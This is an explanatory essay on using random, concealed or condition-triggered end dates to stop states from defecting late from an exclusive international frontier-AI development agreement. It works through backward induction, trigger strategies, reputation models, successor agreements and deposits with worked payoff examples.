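# Uncertain and condition-triggered end dates as a remedy for late defection from technology agreements

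## Why a known last day invites defection

States that agree to hold back from a technology often do so only for a time. If every party knows the last day of the agreement, a party that breaks it on that day faces no later punishment under it, so each has a reason to break it then. Each can also foresee that the others have this reason, which gives it a reason to defect a little earlier, and the same reasoning can be repeated, step by step, back to the day of signature. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and they call its result, the spread of defection from the last period back to the first, unraveling. One family of remedies removes the known last day by drawing the end date by lot, hiding it, or tying it to an event that nobody can date in advance.

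The question matters for AI governance because some proposals would give one international project the sole right, for a limited time, to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). Under such an *exclusive arrangement*, only the joint project may develop AI beyond a stated level, and member states refrain from doing so themselves. Whether an uncertain end date would keep members from defecting depends on why a known one would not, which takes a little game theory to explain.

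### What members would give up, and for how long

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out an early and strict version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Only MAGIC would be allowed to train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power. Its member states would outlaw all other training runs above that limit on their territory, order cloud-computing companies to block them, and verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training) and wanted to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets its initial limit a thousand times higher,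 at 10^27. It also lets a member train above the limit if the project approves and can check that the new model will not meaningfully automate AI research.

In return, members get some safety, since no rival is racing ahead with a system that nobody can control, and a stake in the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expected scientific breakthroughs first, which the consortium could share with every member at little cost, and economic gains from general-purpose systems later. States that would otherwise have no part in the race would also gain some influence over it. A draft by Forethought, a research organization, is more specific. Member countries share the project's profits in proportion to what they invested, vote on its decisions, and may buy the most advanced chips. Countries outside the arrangement that continue training frontier models lose all AI-related trade with it. That is a serious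 penalty, but it works only while the arrangement or a successor exists to enforce it.

According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals to limit AI development envision an end because broad restrictions forgo the benefits of AI along with the dangers. Some authors, however, would never permit certain levels of capability, so for them an agreement needs no end. The MAGIC paper names no end date and no exit clause, though *Taking control* (2023), which argues for the same consortium, would let innovation go ahead once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe. Forethought asks for "at least a short-term monopoly", mainly to give the developer room to slow down at dangerous moments, and its draft treaty is expressly interim. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* records its author's growing hesitation about the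 idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem to the author more likely to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

No exclusive arrangement exists as of late 2026, and no official proposal for one seems to have appeared in the news between October and early December. Governments have asked for looser arrangements. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China plan to exchange testing practices and warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*), though President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" in a speech (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on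 human control of military SI*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The closest arrangement in form is a joint European laboratory that seven countries launched in Paris on 2 December (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*), but they are pooling computing time, and the project is not exclusive. Industry is not pressing for a single developer either. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for common capability limits among companies that continue to compete.

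### One year as a game

Strip the arrangement down to two members who each make one choice a year. A member can restrain itself, which means training nothing above the line outside the joint project, or it can defect. Restraint costs the member that practices it P = 2, in profit and strategic advantage forgone. It gives the other member R = 3, in safety and in freedom from having to race. The units are arbitrary, and only their proportions matter. If both restrain themselves, each receives 3 and pays 2, which leaves 1. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

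| Payoff to a member that... | if the other restrains itself | if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| restrains itself | 1 | −2 |
| defects | 3 | 0 |

This is the *one-period game*, which treats a single year in isolation, with no past or future. Defecting gives a member 2 more than restraint whatever the other does (3 instead of 1 if the other shows restraint, 0 instead of −2 if it defects). So both defect and get 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would get from mutual restraint. Mutual defection is the only *equilibrium*, meaning a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

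These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed such puzzles in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory because of its possible use in nuclear strategy. (The entry uses the letters R and P differently, for the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection.) The payoffs also meet a condition that writers usually add for the repeated game, that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Alternating between 3 and −2 averages half a unit a year, which is less than the 1 unit each gets from mutual cooperation.

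Repetition changes the problem because a member can make its conduct this year depend on what the other did before. The simplest such plan is a *trigger strategy*, in which a member restrains itself until someone defects and never does so again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as GRIM. It suits AI rather well because it needs no court or army to enforce it; the only punishment is that everyone goes back to developing AI on their own. Finke, who deliberately assumes a pessimistic setting in which no signatory can switch off another's computers, expects that great powers would have only minor material reasons to comply and would do so mostly to protect their reputations.

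If its partner plays a trigger strategy, a member that defects gets 3 this year instead of 1, then 0 instead of 1 in every later year the agreement would have lasted. The immediate gain of 2 equals two years of the benefit from continued cooperation, so the *breakaway gain* is two years. A member does better to defect only if it expects fewer than two further years of mutual restraint.

The incentive to comply therefore depends on how much future the agreement has left. The *continuation probability* is the chance that an agreement in force now will still be in force next period. The *hazard rate* is one minus that, the chance that the agreement ends at the close of this period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls the continuation probability the "shadow of the future", and notes that a constant chance of ending is mathematically almost equivalent to a constant discount on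 later payoffs. A government that cares less about next year therefore behaves much like one that doubts the agreement will last that long. The running example does not discount later payoffs.

### Ten years, worked backward

Now let the agreement run for exactly ten years. The continuation probability is 1 after each of the first nine years and 0 after the tenth. Suppose to begin with that one member trusts the other to follow a trigger strategy to the very end, and asks when, if ever, it should break away. Its total over the ten years depends on the year in which it first defects:

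| First defection in | year 7 | year 8 | year 9 | year 10 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year total | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

A member loses by breaking away in year 7 or earlier, breaks even in year 8, and gains in either of the last two years. Its best plan is to cooperate for nine years and defect in the tenth. The breakaway gain is worth two years of the agreement's benefits, so punishment can't outweigh it once fewer than two years remain. If this were the only problem, an exclusive arrangement with a published end date would lose its last year or two, and its members might well accept the loss.

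But the other member can read the same table. Neither should expect restraint in year 10, and from there the argument runs as follows.

In year 10 there is no next year, so the members face the one-period game and both defect. In year 9 each knows that both will defect in year 10 whatever happens now. Restraint in year 9 therefore cannot secure restraint in year 10, and a threat to defect in year 10 does not deter, since the member making it would defect anyway. Year 9 is then also a one-period game, and both defect. The same reasoning applies to year 8 and each earlier year, so both defect from year 1 onward. Each receives a total of 0, instead of the 10 it would have received if both had shown restraint for all ten years.

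Permanent defection is the only *subgame-perfect* equilibrium of the repeated game. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' plans remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points the players never reach. A trigger strategy fails this test in a game known to end after year 10, because it requires restraint in year 10 after nine good years, and restraint in the last year is never a best reply.

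The argument gives the same result however long the agreement lasts and however small the temptation to defect, which is reason to doubt it. A hundred-year agreement unravels just as a ten-year one does, only in more steps. If restraint reduced a member's payoff by 0.1 a year instead of 2, mutual restraint would yield 2.9 a year and a defector would gain only 0.1, yet the argument would still predict defection every year, and each member would lose 29 units over the decade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that people who play long games of fixed length behave much like people who play games of indeterminate length, except in the last few rounds. The laboratory results are more detailed, but even this summary suggests that at least one of the argument's premises is often false.

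### What the argument takes for granted

*The last round is common knowledge.* Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. An end date in a published treaty comes about as close to this as anything in politics, because each government has signed the text in front of the others.

Cooperation can unravel even if the members don't know the exact end date, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gregory Kavka, in 1983, with the observation that a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough. If the members were still cooperating when they reached the limit, they would know the round was the last and would defect, so they would defect in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The same argument would imply that a shopkeeper and his customer should cheat each other on the first day,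 because he cannot make more than one sale a second or live a thousand years, and both of them know it. The encyclopedia answers that the standard theory assumes players who know every continuation probability from the start, and therefore know exactly when it falls to zero, while shopkeepers don't know these probabilities.

Becker and Cudd, whose argument the entry also reports, showed that the induction doesn't even require an upper limit on the number of rounds. If the probability of continuing falls low and stays low, the players can work out a round in which the future gains from cooperating no longer outweigh the temptation to defect, and the induction starts there. The entry's reasonable objection is that nobody could calculate that round, let alone trust the other side to have calculated the same one. This objection is strong for shopkeepers but weaker for treaties, because a treaty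 can state its latest possible end date or its odds of ending, which gives its members information that ordinary people lack.

*The one-period game has a single equilibrium.* If mutual defection were not the only stable outcome of the last year, members would not be bound to defect in it. Suppose governments come to believe that a lone breakaway would probably end in disaster, and value it at 0.5 instead of 3. Then mutual restraint, at 1, is also an equilibrium. No member gains by defecting alone, and members who expect restraint from each other can keep it up until the final day without any threat. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Finke assumes that signatories would see the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s, and governments that held that view firmly might be playing something closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Relying on this would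 be rash, because the belief has to survive until the last day, and an agreement is most likely to be near its end when its members have come to think the danger is smaller.

The second stable outcome need not involve restraint. Suppose the members also keep up a channel for reporting accidents, which is worth 3 a year to each while both maintain it and nothing once either stops. Neither gains by being the only one to drop it or the only one to maintain it, so keeping it and abandoning it are both equilibria. A member that breaks the AI agreement in year 9 gains 2, but loses 3 in year 10 if the other responds by closing the channel. With that threat in place, restraint holds through year 9 and fails only in year 10, instead of failing in all ten years.

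The backward-induction argument assumes that rationality is common knowledge. To defect in year 10, a member needs only to understand its own payoffs. To defect in year 9 because of the induction, it must also know that the other member is rational. In year 8 it must know that the other knows this about it, and by year 1 the argument requires nine levels of such knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that frequent cooperation can become rational if one player thinks there is a slight chance that the other will do something other than defect forever. It can even be enough for her to suspect that the other believes she has such doubts. The reputation models that grew out of this observation do not require uncertainty about the end date.

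According to the same entry, Wlodek Rabinowicz and others have raised another objection. The induction assumes that after eight years of unbroken restraint each member still expects the other to defect in year 9, as a rational player would, but on this theory a rational player would already have defected eight times. Some philosophers conclude that the assumptions undermine themselves. If a player can make the other doubt her rationality by cooperating, and profit from the doubt, it is no longer clear that defecting from the start was rational. This dispute is unresolved, but the practical implications for governments seem fairly plain. Ministers change, motives are opaque, and no intelligence service could supply nine links of certainty about a foreign cabinet. For that reason alone, full unraveling to the first year looks implausible. Defection in the last years is still plausible because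 it needs only the first link or two.

In the example, the world stops after year 10, so nothing after the end depends on conduct before it. Real members go on trading, negotiating and holding grudges, and they may punish a member that cheated on the last day in some other forum. How severe that punishment would be is hard to predict in this case. Finke notes that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with states that lack it, but that it is uncertain whether they will. A state that defects to gain a technological lead may get far enough ahead that it no longer needs other states' good opinion, and so could escape the consequences of defecting.

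### Ways to defect, and ways to blur the end

End-game defection means breaking or secretly undercutting an agreement because its end is near and later punishment no longer matters. One form is *open breach*, such as when a member starts a forbidden training run in its national data center in the final year without denying it. Another is *early exit*, such as when a member invokes a withdrawal clause a few months before the agreement expires to leave before the others. A third is *secret preparation*, such as when a member obeys every rule while stockpiling chips and preparing a training run to start as soon as the agreement expires. Finke sees secret preparation as a weakness of any fixed expiry date, because developers who are confident that the agreement will not be renewed can use the remaining time to get ready.

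The ten-year game describes open breach well because it assumes that each member sees at the end of each year what the other has done. It fits early exit less well, because a member that must announce its departure in advance gives the others time to resume development too, and may gain little of the payoff of 3 that a surprise exit would have earned. It fits secret preparation worst, because a trigger strategy responds to what a partner can observe, and a member that is only preparing looks exactly like one that is complying. Arguments about when members will openly break an agreement therefore do not necessarily apply to secret preparation.

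The remedies discussed below all target the premise that the last round is common knowledge. They leave in place the assumption of common knowledge of rationality and, usually, the assumption that nothing after the end depends on earlier conduct.

A *random end date* is set by a lottery whose odds are public and whose result nobody knows in advance. For example, at the close of each year officials publicly draw one ball from an urn of nine white balls and one black, and the arrangement ends if the ball is black. The hazard rate is then 0.1 every year, and the members never reach a year that they know to be the last, so the induction cannot start. But they still have common knowledge of the odds, so Kavka's observation applies again if the treaty adds a *latest possible date*, by which the agreement is certain to have ended. That date restores a known last round.

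A *concealed end date* has already been set, but some or all members do not know it, or it is not common knowledge among them. For example, the negotiators' lawyers seal a date in an envelope on the day of signature, and a neutral custodian opens it only when that date arrives. Concealment can work, at least in principle, even after the secret has partly leaked. If two members have each learned the date privately, and neither knows that the other has, it is still not common knowledge.

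A *condition-triggered end date* comes when a stated event occurs, or when a stated body finds that it has occurred. For example, an agreement might end when a panel of scientists from all member states certifies that developers can reliably control systems above the line. This removes the known last round only while nobody can forecast the event. Once the members can see the certificate coming, they face the same incentives as in year 8 or 9 of the ten-year game. Unlike a lottery or an envelope, though, a condition lets the members choose the circumstances in which the agreement ends. If the event that ends it also removes most of the advantage of moving first, defecting alone may by then be worth less than another year of mutual restraint, in which case mutual defection is no longer the only equilibrium of the final year.

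## Reputation and stakes that outlast the agreement

Members may keep an agreement even when they all know its last day, because a member may doubt that its partner is as selfish as backward induction assumes, or because the members may still have something valuable to settle with each other after it ends. An uncertain end date therefore has to improve on the cooperation that a known date might already allow, rather than on complete unraveling.

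### A partner who might mean it

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) wanted to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for much of a game whose length they know. They kept the last round fixed and publicly known, and added one source of uncertainty. The running example is a special case of their game, so their results apply to it directly.

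The two members are A and B. A thinks there is a chance q that B is a *committed reciprocator*, which restrains itself in year 1 and then copies what A did the year before (game theorists call this tit-for-tat). Otherwise B is selfish, like A.

If B ever does something that a reciprocator would not do, A learns that B is selfish. Backward induction then applies to the remaining years, and both members get 0 in each of them. So a selfish B can lose future payoffs by revealing that it is selfish.

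A has a reason to give B a chance. Suppose A expects a selfish B to defect from the first day. If A does the same, it gets 3 in year 1 from a reciprocator and nothing afterwards, which averages 3q. A can instead restrain itself for as long as B does and defect only in year 10, which earns 12 against a reciprocator and loses 2 against a selfish partner. This plan is better if q is above 2/11, or about 18 percent, so above that level defection by both from the start is no longer an equilibrium. With N rounds the threshold is 2/(N + 1), so in a game of a hundred rounds a 2 percent chance is about enough.

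A selfish B can now profit by pretending to be a reciprocator. Defecting earns it 3 once and nothing afterward, while cooperating earns it 1 a year and leaves it free to defect later. A may suspect this and still cooperate, because it also earns 1 a year while B cooperates.

Near the end, the imitation is no longer worthwhile. If q is at least 2/3, one equilibrium is simple enough to work out by hand. Both members restrain themselves for eight years, a selfish B defects in year 9, and A defects in year 10. B does not wait until year 10 because it knows that A will defect then anyway, which makes B's reputation worthless after year 9. With a smaller q, the last phase is more complicated, and Kreps and colleagues did not solve it. They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. So in a long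 enough game, defection is confined to a small share of the rounds, and in the equilibria that are best for the players, it occurs only in a last phase.

A ten-year treaty may not be long enough for reputation to prevent defection. With q at 10 percent and the payoffs of the running example, the proof rules out defection only while more than 143 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues warned that their bounds are loose. In one case, where the partner is certain to be a reciprocator, the bound allows defection in the last ten rounds, but a sensible player would defect only in the last one. Even so, ten annual rounds are few. Monthly inspections would make that 120 rounds and lower the 18 percent threshold to under 2 percent, provided that a member that cheats for a month gains only a month's advantage. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*,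 tested the model directly and found that it predicted behavior fairly well.

The model requires each member to see what the other has done and to have the right kind of doubt about what the other will do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* notes that the prediction seems to depend on which committed type the modeler adds. For example, a small chance that B will show restraint *whatever A does* gives A no reason to behave well.

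The doubt can be very slight, however. Kreps and colleagues described a case in which B is selfish, A knows this, and B knows that A knows, but A is not sure whether B knows that A knows. B still acts like a reciprocator until near the end, and A still cooperates in the hope that B thinks A is fooled. So good intelligence about a foreign government's motives would not necessarily destroy cooperation.

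A second model uses a different kind of uncertainty, which may be more natural between governments. Each member sees a small chance that the other would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperative partner. A government would have that preference if it valued a lone breakaway at 0.5 because it feared disaster. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then one equilibrium, but it comes about only if each side expects it of the other. Both members' payoffs must also be uncertain, because uncertainty about B's payoffs alone achieves nothing if everyone knows that A would exploit B.

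### Something left to win after the last day

The second way to hold members to a known end date works even if everyone is certain that everyone else is selfish. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a sufficiently long game of known length has equilibria that come close to any average payoff the players could jointly achieve, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains how the proof works. If the one-period game has a better and a worse equilibrium for each player, the players can set aside some final rounds to reward a player that has cooperated with a good equilibrium and punish one that has cheated with its worst. Both the reward and the punishment are credible because each is an equilibrium. The number of rounds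 set aside doesn't depend on the length of the game.

A successor agreement could do the same job for a treaty. It would work like the accident-reporting channel in the ten-year game, except that it would start after year 10. Suppose the successor is worth V to each member if both sign and nothing if either refuses, and the members plan to sign only if everyone has shown restraint for all ten years. A member that defects in year 10 then gains 2 and loses V, and one that defects earlier gains the same 2 but loses more. Restraint therefore holds in every year, including the last, if V is greater than 2, meaning the successor is worth more than two years of the present agreement. This threshold stays the same if the present agreement is longer.

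The threat's weakness is that both members would still be better off signing after a breach. The cheated member has to give up V to punish the other, and it may well prefer to forgive. If the other member expects forgiveness, the threat does not deter it from cheating.

Deposits are better in this respect because the injured party gains from enforcing the penalty. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) analyzes a version in which the players pay into a pot at the start and divide it at the end. Each proposes a division, and they receive the money only if the proposals match. An equal split is an equilibrium, and so is a split that leaves a cheat with nothing. In the running example, each member might have 2.5 in the pot at the end of year 10. A member that breached in the last year would gain 2 but forfeit its 2.5 to the other member.

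Because deposits earn interest, the initial payment can be tiny in a very long game, but over ten years at 5 percent, members would still have to deposit about three-fifths of the final sum. A custodian would have to keep the money for some time after the last day, or a member could cheat in the final weeks and collect its deposit before inspectors found out. The joint project could also hold back part of each member's share of the profits as a deposit.

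Access to trade can serve the same purpose if the penalty continues after the treaty ends. Members would have to agree at the start that whoever broke the treaty would lose access for some years after its end, and be willing to bear their own share of the lost trade.

In their 1996 paper, Benoît and Krishna describe any repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game" whose form and length they leave open. An infinite future, a pot of money and a successor treaty are all end-games in this sense. The end-game contains a threat of size M if it has one good equilibrium and, for each player, another in which that player gets at least M less. In a game like the running example, M only has to exceed 2, which is what a player can gain by defecting once. Patient players in a long enough game can then sustain nearly any outcome that gives everyone more than they could secure alone.

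The same paper gives a numerical example of Becker and Cudd's point that cooperation can unravel without a last round. Mutual cooperation yields 2, mutual defection 0, and exploiting the other side 5. The continuation probability falls toward one half, so no round is certain to be the last. Constant defection is still the only equilibrium, because the expected value of future cooperation eventually drops to about 2, while defecting immediately gains 3 more than cooperating. If exploitation yields 4, cooperation becomes possible again.

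Smith also worked out what happens when some players have nothing to lose at the end. In one three-player example, only the third player does better in one equilibrium of the one-period game than in another. The other two can use that difference to control how the third player acts, and the third player's actions can then reward or punish the second. Together, the second and third players can reward or punish the first. The second player has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only if the game lasts at least five rounds, and the first only if it lasts at least nineteen. Players who can't be rewarded or punished even indirectly get their one-period payoff in every equilibrium, however long the game. By analogy, a treaty has to give each member something to lose at the end, either directly or through other members. A large prize for most members does not make up for one member having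 nothing at stake.

### Moving the stakes toward the end

Members might also comply for longer if more of the benefits came late. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested this idea on a small scale. At the University of Wisconsin, 110 students played 1,100 two-period games, never meeting the same partner twice. In each period, a student could either take x points for herself or give 3x points to her partner. The values of x in the two periods always added up to 10, but the split varied at random.

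When all the stakes were in the first period, 13 percent of students cooperated in that period. When 90 percent of the stakes were in the second period, 78 percent cooperated in the first but only 8 percent in the second. Pairs earned the most, 32.7 points on average, when the second period carried 60 percent of the stakes. Mutual defection throughout would have earned them 20 points and mutual cooperation 60. Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that the best second-period stakes are between one and a half and two times those of the first.

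Early cooperation seldom lasted. Of the 232 games that opened with mutual cooperation and had something at stake in both periods, only 26 also ended with it. Late stakes encouraged students to cooperate early on, but many then defected to take the larger prize.

The same could happen to an exclusive arrangement if the joint project's systems became more valuable each year, since the value of breaking away would probably rise too. In the experiment, the reward for cooperation and the temptation to defect grew together. A deposit, by contrast, raises the cost of a late breach without raising the gain. So if negotiators want to delay benefits, it seems safer to delay paying out money than to delay sharing the most powerful technology. Two-period games between anonymous students are weak evidence about governments, but the students did face a similar kind of temptation.

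### Whether governments would behave this way

All these models assume that players stay in the game, but governments leave office. A leader who expects to leave after year 5 and cares only about her own term does better by defecting in year 4 or 5, even if the treaty runs for another five years. Benoît and Krishna's 1996 paper offers a partial answer with a model in which players of different generations overlap. Older players receive their best outcomes shortly before they leave, and younger players provide them because refusing would end cooperation and they would lose their own turn. The political equivalent would be some visible reward for a compliant government before it leaves office, along with a successor that accepts its obligations. Ministries and parties provide some of this continuity, though an opposition that campaigned against the treaty might reject the bargain. A change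 of government also creates new uncertainty about the government's type, which could restore a ruined reputation or erase a good one.

A more serious difficulty is that the models hold the temptation to defect constant. Suppose AI is so close to a decisive capability by year 10 that breaking away would bring 12 instead of 3. Defecting then gains a member 11 over mutual restraint, so a successor agreement or deposit would have to be worth more than 11 to stop it, which is more than the whole agreement yields a member in ten years. A great power probably would not leave that much in someone else's custody. And a member with a large enough lead may be impossible to punish.

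One reply is that a government that cheated on an AI treaty might lose out in several other dealings at once, from loans to shared intelligence. This adds to the end-game threat without anyone funding a deposit. It can also affect a state with little at stake in the AI agreement itself, much as Smith's chain affects his first player. The reply is persuasive for most possible members, because they depend heavily on their partners and could not get far ahead on their own.

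The argument that reputation and other lasting stakes deter defection is less persuasive for the one or two states closest to the frontier, whose late defection an uncertain end date would most need to prevent. These states would gain the most from a late breakaway, and other countries often depend on them more than they depend on other countries. Having many dealings also does not spread the risk if a single shift in power would devalue all of them together.

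## Random end dates

Under a published ten-year term, a member does better by defecting once it expects fewer than two more years of cooperation. If a lottery with constant odds decides when the agreement ends, members can expect the same number of further years however long it has lasted. This prevents late defection if that number is large enough, which depends on the odds and on how much a member could gain by defecting.

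### How long members must expect the agreement to last

Take the urn with nine white balls and one black, and suppose that officials put each white ball back after the draw. The hazard rate, h, is then 0.1 every year. An agreement in force this year has a chance of 1 − h of surviving into next year, (1 − h)² of surviving into the year after that, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of further years:

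(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + … = (1 − h)/h

If h is 0.1, the agreement is expected to last nine more years, or ten counting the current one. This expectation is the same in year 1 and in year 30.

Suppose a member believes that its partner follows a trigger strategy. If it restrains itself for as long as the agreement lasts, it expects a total of 1/h, one unit for each year. If it defects now, it gets 3 this year and nothing afterward. So restraint is at least as good when 3 is no more than 1/h, which means a hazard rate of at most one third. Equivalently, the breakaway gain of two years' worth of benefit must not exceed the (1 − h)/h further years the member can expect. The partner's threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of every single year and no year is certain to be the last.

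The same rule works for other payoffs. In Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris, in *Time Flies*, mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection 1 and lone defection 5, and cooperation holds if the continuation probability is above one quarter. Cooperation there is worth 3 more than mutual defection, and lone defection 4 more, or one and a third years of benefit. That is a mild temptation, so the players can put up with a hazard rate of nearly three quarters. An exclusive arrangement would probably face much stronger ones:

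| Payoff in the year of defection | Breakaway gain, in years of benefit | Highest workable hazard rate | Shortest workable expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 33% | 3 years |
| 10 | 9 | 10% | 10 years |
| 12 | 11 | 8.3% | 12 years |
| 20 | 19 | 5% | 20 years |

The more a state stands to gain from defecting, the longer it must expect the agreement to last if it is to stay in. This is a problem for anyone who wants a short monopoly, as Forethought does. The agreement could also end much earlier or later than expected. At a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, it has a 23 percent chance of ending within five years and a 13 percent chance of lasting more than forty. Negotiators who want to prevent defection when the temptation is strong would have to accept both possibilities.

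Impatience makes the requirement stricter. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that an indefinite horizon still leads to inefficient equilibria if players heavily discount later payoffs. Even moderate discounting can be enough if the temptation to defect is strong. Suppose a government values each year's benefit 10 percent less than the previous year's. If defection would yield 10, an agreement with no chance of ending would barely keep this government from defecting, and adding any random chance of ending would make defection the better choice.

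Slow detection has a similar effect. The running example assumes that a breach is detected within a year. If inspectors need two years, a defector can collect 3 twice, provided the agreement survives the first draw, and the highest workable hazard rate falls from 33 to about 18 percent. Better inspection could therefore partly substitute for a longer expected lifetime.

### Why good odds do not guarantee restraint

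Meeting the threshold makes restraint possible, but permanent defection is an equilibrium whatever the odds. A member that expects its partner to defect every year loses 2 each time it restrains itself, for no gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a *folk theorem* according to which mutual cooperation could make up any fraction of the rounds in equilibrium, from none to all.

The experiment in *Facing the Grim Truth* removed this uncertainty by having subjects play against a robot that they knew would follow the trigger strategy. Their best policy was therefore to cooperate whenever the continuation probability was above 0.5. Governments cannot be this sure of each other, but they can talk, and signing a treaty is a fairly strong signal of which equilibrium they mean to play. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a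 separate critical discount factor for players who can communicate before choosing their strategies.

The further the lottery's hazard rate is below the threshold, the less confidence a member needs in its partner. Suppose the member thinks there is a chance q that its partner will follow a trigger strategy, and that the partner will otherwise defect from the first day. If the member also follows a trigger strategy, it earns 1/h against the first kind of partner and loses 2 against the second. If it defects at once, it earns 3 against the first and nothing against the second. The trigger strategy is therefore the better choice if q is at least 2h/(1 − h). At a hazard rate of 10 percent, a 22 percent chance is enough. At the threshold of one third, the member has to be certain of its partner, so the slightest doubt would make the treaty fail.

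Inspectors also make mistakes, and under a trigger strategy a false alarm ends restraint permanently. A 5 percent annual chance of a false alarm, combined with a 10 percent lottery, reduces the continuation probability to 85.5 percent. The largest payoff from defection that the agreement can withstand drops from 10 to about 7.

One answer is to forgive some apparent breaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula for *generous tit-for-tat*, a strategy that copies the partner's last move but lets some defections pass. With the running example's payoffs and no chance of the game ending, a member could forgive one defection in three without inviting exploitation. A lottery with a 10 percent chance of ending the game each round lowers that to about one in four, because the partner may never face retaliation. If the chance is one third, forgiving any defections would invite exploitation.

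### Lotteries with changing odds

A treaty need not hold its odds constant. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games*, give the condition for any pattern of continuation probabilities, and for temptations that change over time. Write δₜ for the continuation probability in period t, and eₜ for the expected number of periods still to come after it. Then

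eₜ = δₜ(1 + eₜ₊₁)

If cooperation yields 1 a period and mutual defection yields 0, trigger strategies sustain cooperation when, at every date t the game can reach, the whole payoff from defecting is at most 1 + eₜ. The breakaway gain is that payoff minus the 1 the member would have received by cooperating in that period, so it must be at most eₜ.

The words "every date" matter. Suppose the members toss a coin at the close of every fifth year and end the agreement if it lands heads. Its expected lifetime is ten years, the same as with the urn. In a year with a toss, though, a member can expect only five further years, compared with nine in any year under the urn. The coin therefore would not deter a member whose breakaway gain is six years, but the urn would. If the temptation is constant, no lottery with the same expected lifetime deters defection better than one with a constant hazard rate.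 Under every such lottery, a member can expect nine further years in year 1, and with a constant rate that number never falls.

A constant hazard rate is no longer the natural choice if the temptation to defect grows. For example, if the breakaway gain is two years at first, rises by one each year until it reaches eleven in year 10, and stays there, the hazard rate could start as high as 50 percent but would have to fall to 25 percent by year 5 and to about 8 percent from year 10 onward. The agreement would therefore have to become less likely to end as AI systems became more valuable and members more impatient to build their own. Few legislatures would readily approve that schedule. It is also the reverse of what happens when an agreement ends on a condition that its members can see approaching, since the chance of ending then rises over time.

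Milchtaich and Weiss were mainly interested in temptations that shrink, for instance because players who have cooperated for a long time come to care about each other. For the fixed ten-year agreement, their condition allows defection to pay up to 3 in year 8, 2 in year 9 and 1 in year 10. If the temptation falls that fast, restraint can last to the final day without a lottery. They warn that cooperation can be vulnerable in the middle periods, when the remaining future is shorter than at the start but the temptation may not have fallen enough to make up for it. If cooperation fails in one period, that can also undo it in earlier periods.

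### What a latest possible date does to the lottery

Governments asked to join a lottery would probably want some limit on how long it could bind them. The obvious compromise is to draw the last year at random from years 1 to 10, each equally likely, and to reveal at the close of each year only whether the agreement is over. Nobody then knows the last year in advance, but everybody knows that it cannot come after year 10. The odds change as the agreement ages:

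| Year | Chance that the agreement is still in force | Hazard rate that year | Expected further years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 17% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| 7 | 40% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 20% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 0 |

In each of the first six years, members can expect at least two more years of the agreement, and the threat of losing them would be enough to deter defection if everyone believed that restraint would continue. From year 7, that threat is no longer enough. If the agreement reaches year 10, both members will know that it is the last year, so backward induction runs from there to year 1, just as it did with a published end date. This holds even though the agreement has only a one in ten chance of reaching year 10.

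A random end date does reduce what a member can expect to gain by defecting, though. Suppose a member trusts its partner to follow a trigger strategy to the end, and chooses the best time to defect. In the fixed ten-year agreement, it expects to gain 2 units on top of the 10 it would get from permanent restraint. In the lottery over years 1 to 10, the best plan is to defect in year 8 or 9, if the agreement lasts that long, and the expected gain at the time of signing is only 0.3 on top of 5.5. With a 10 percent annual lottery and a latest possible date thirty years away, the expected gain is less than 0.1 on top of 9.6.

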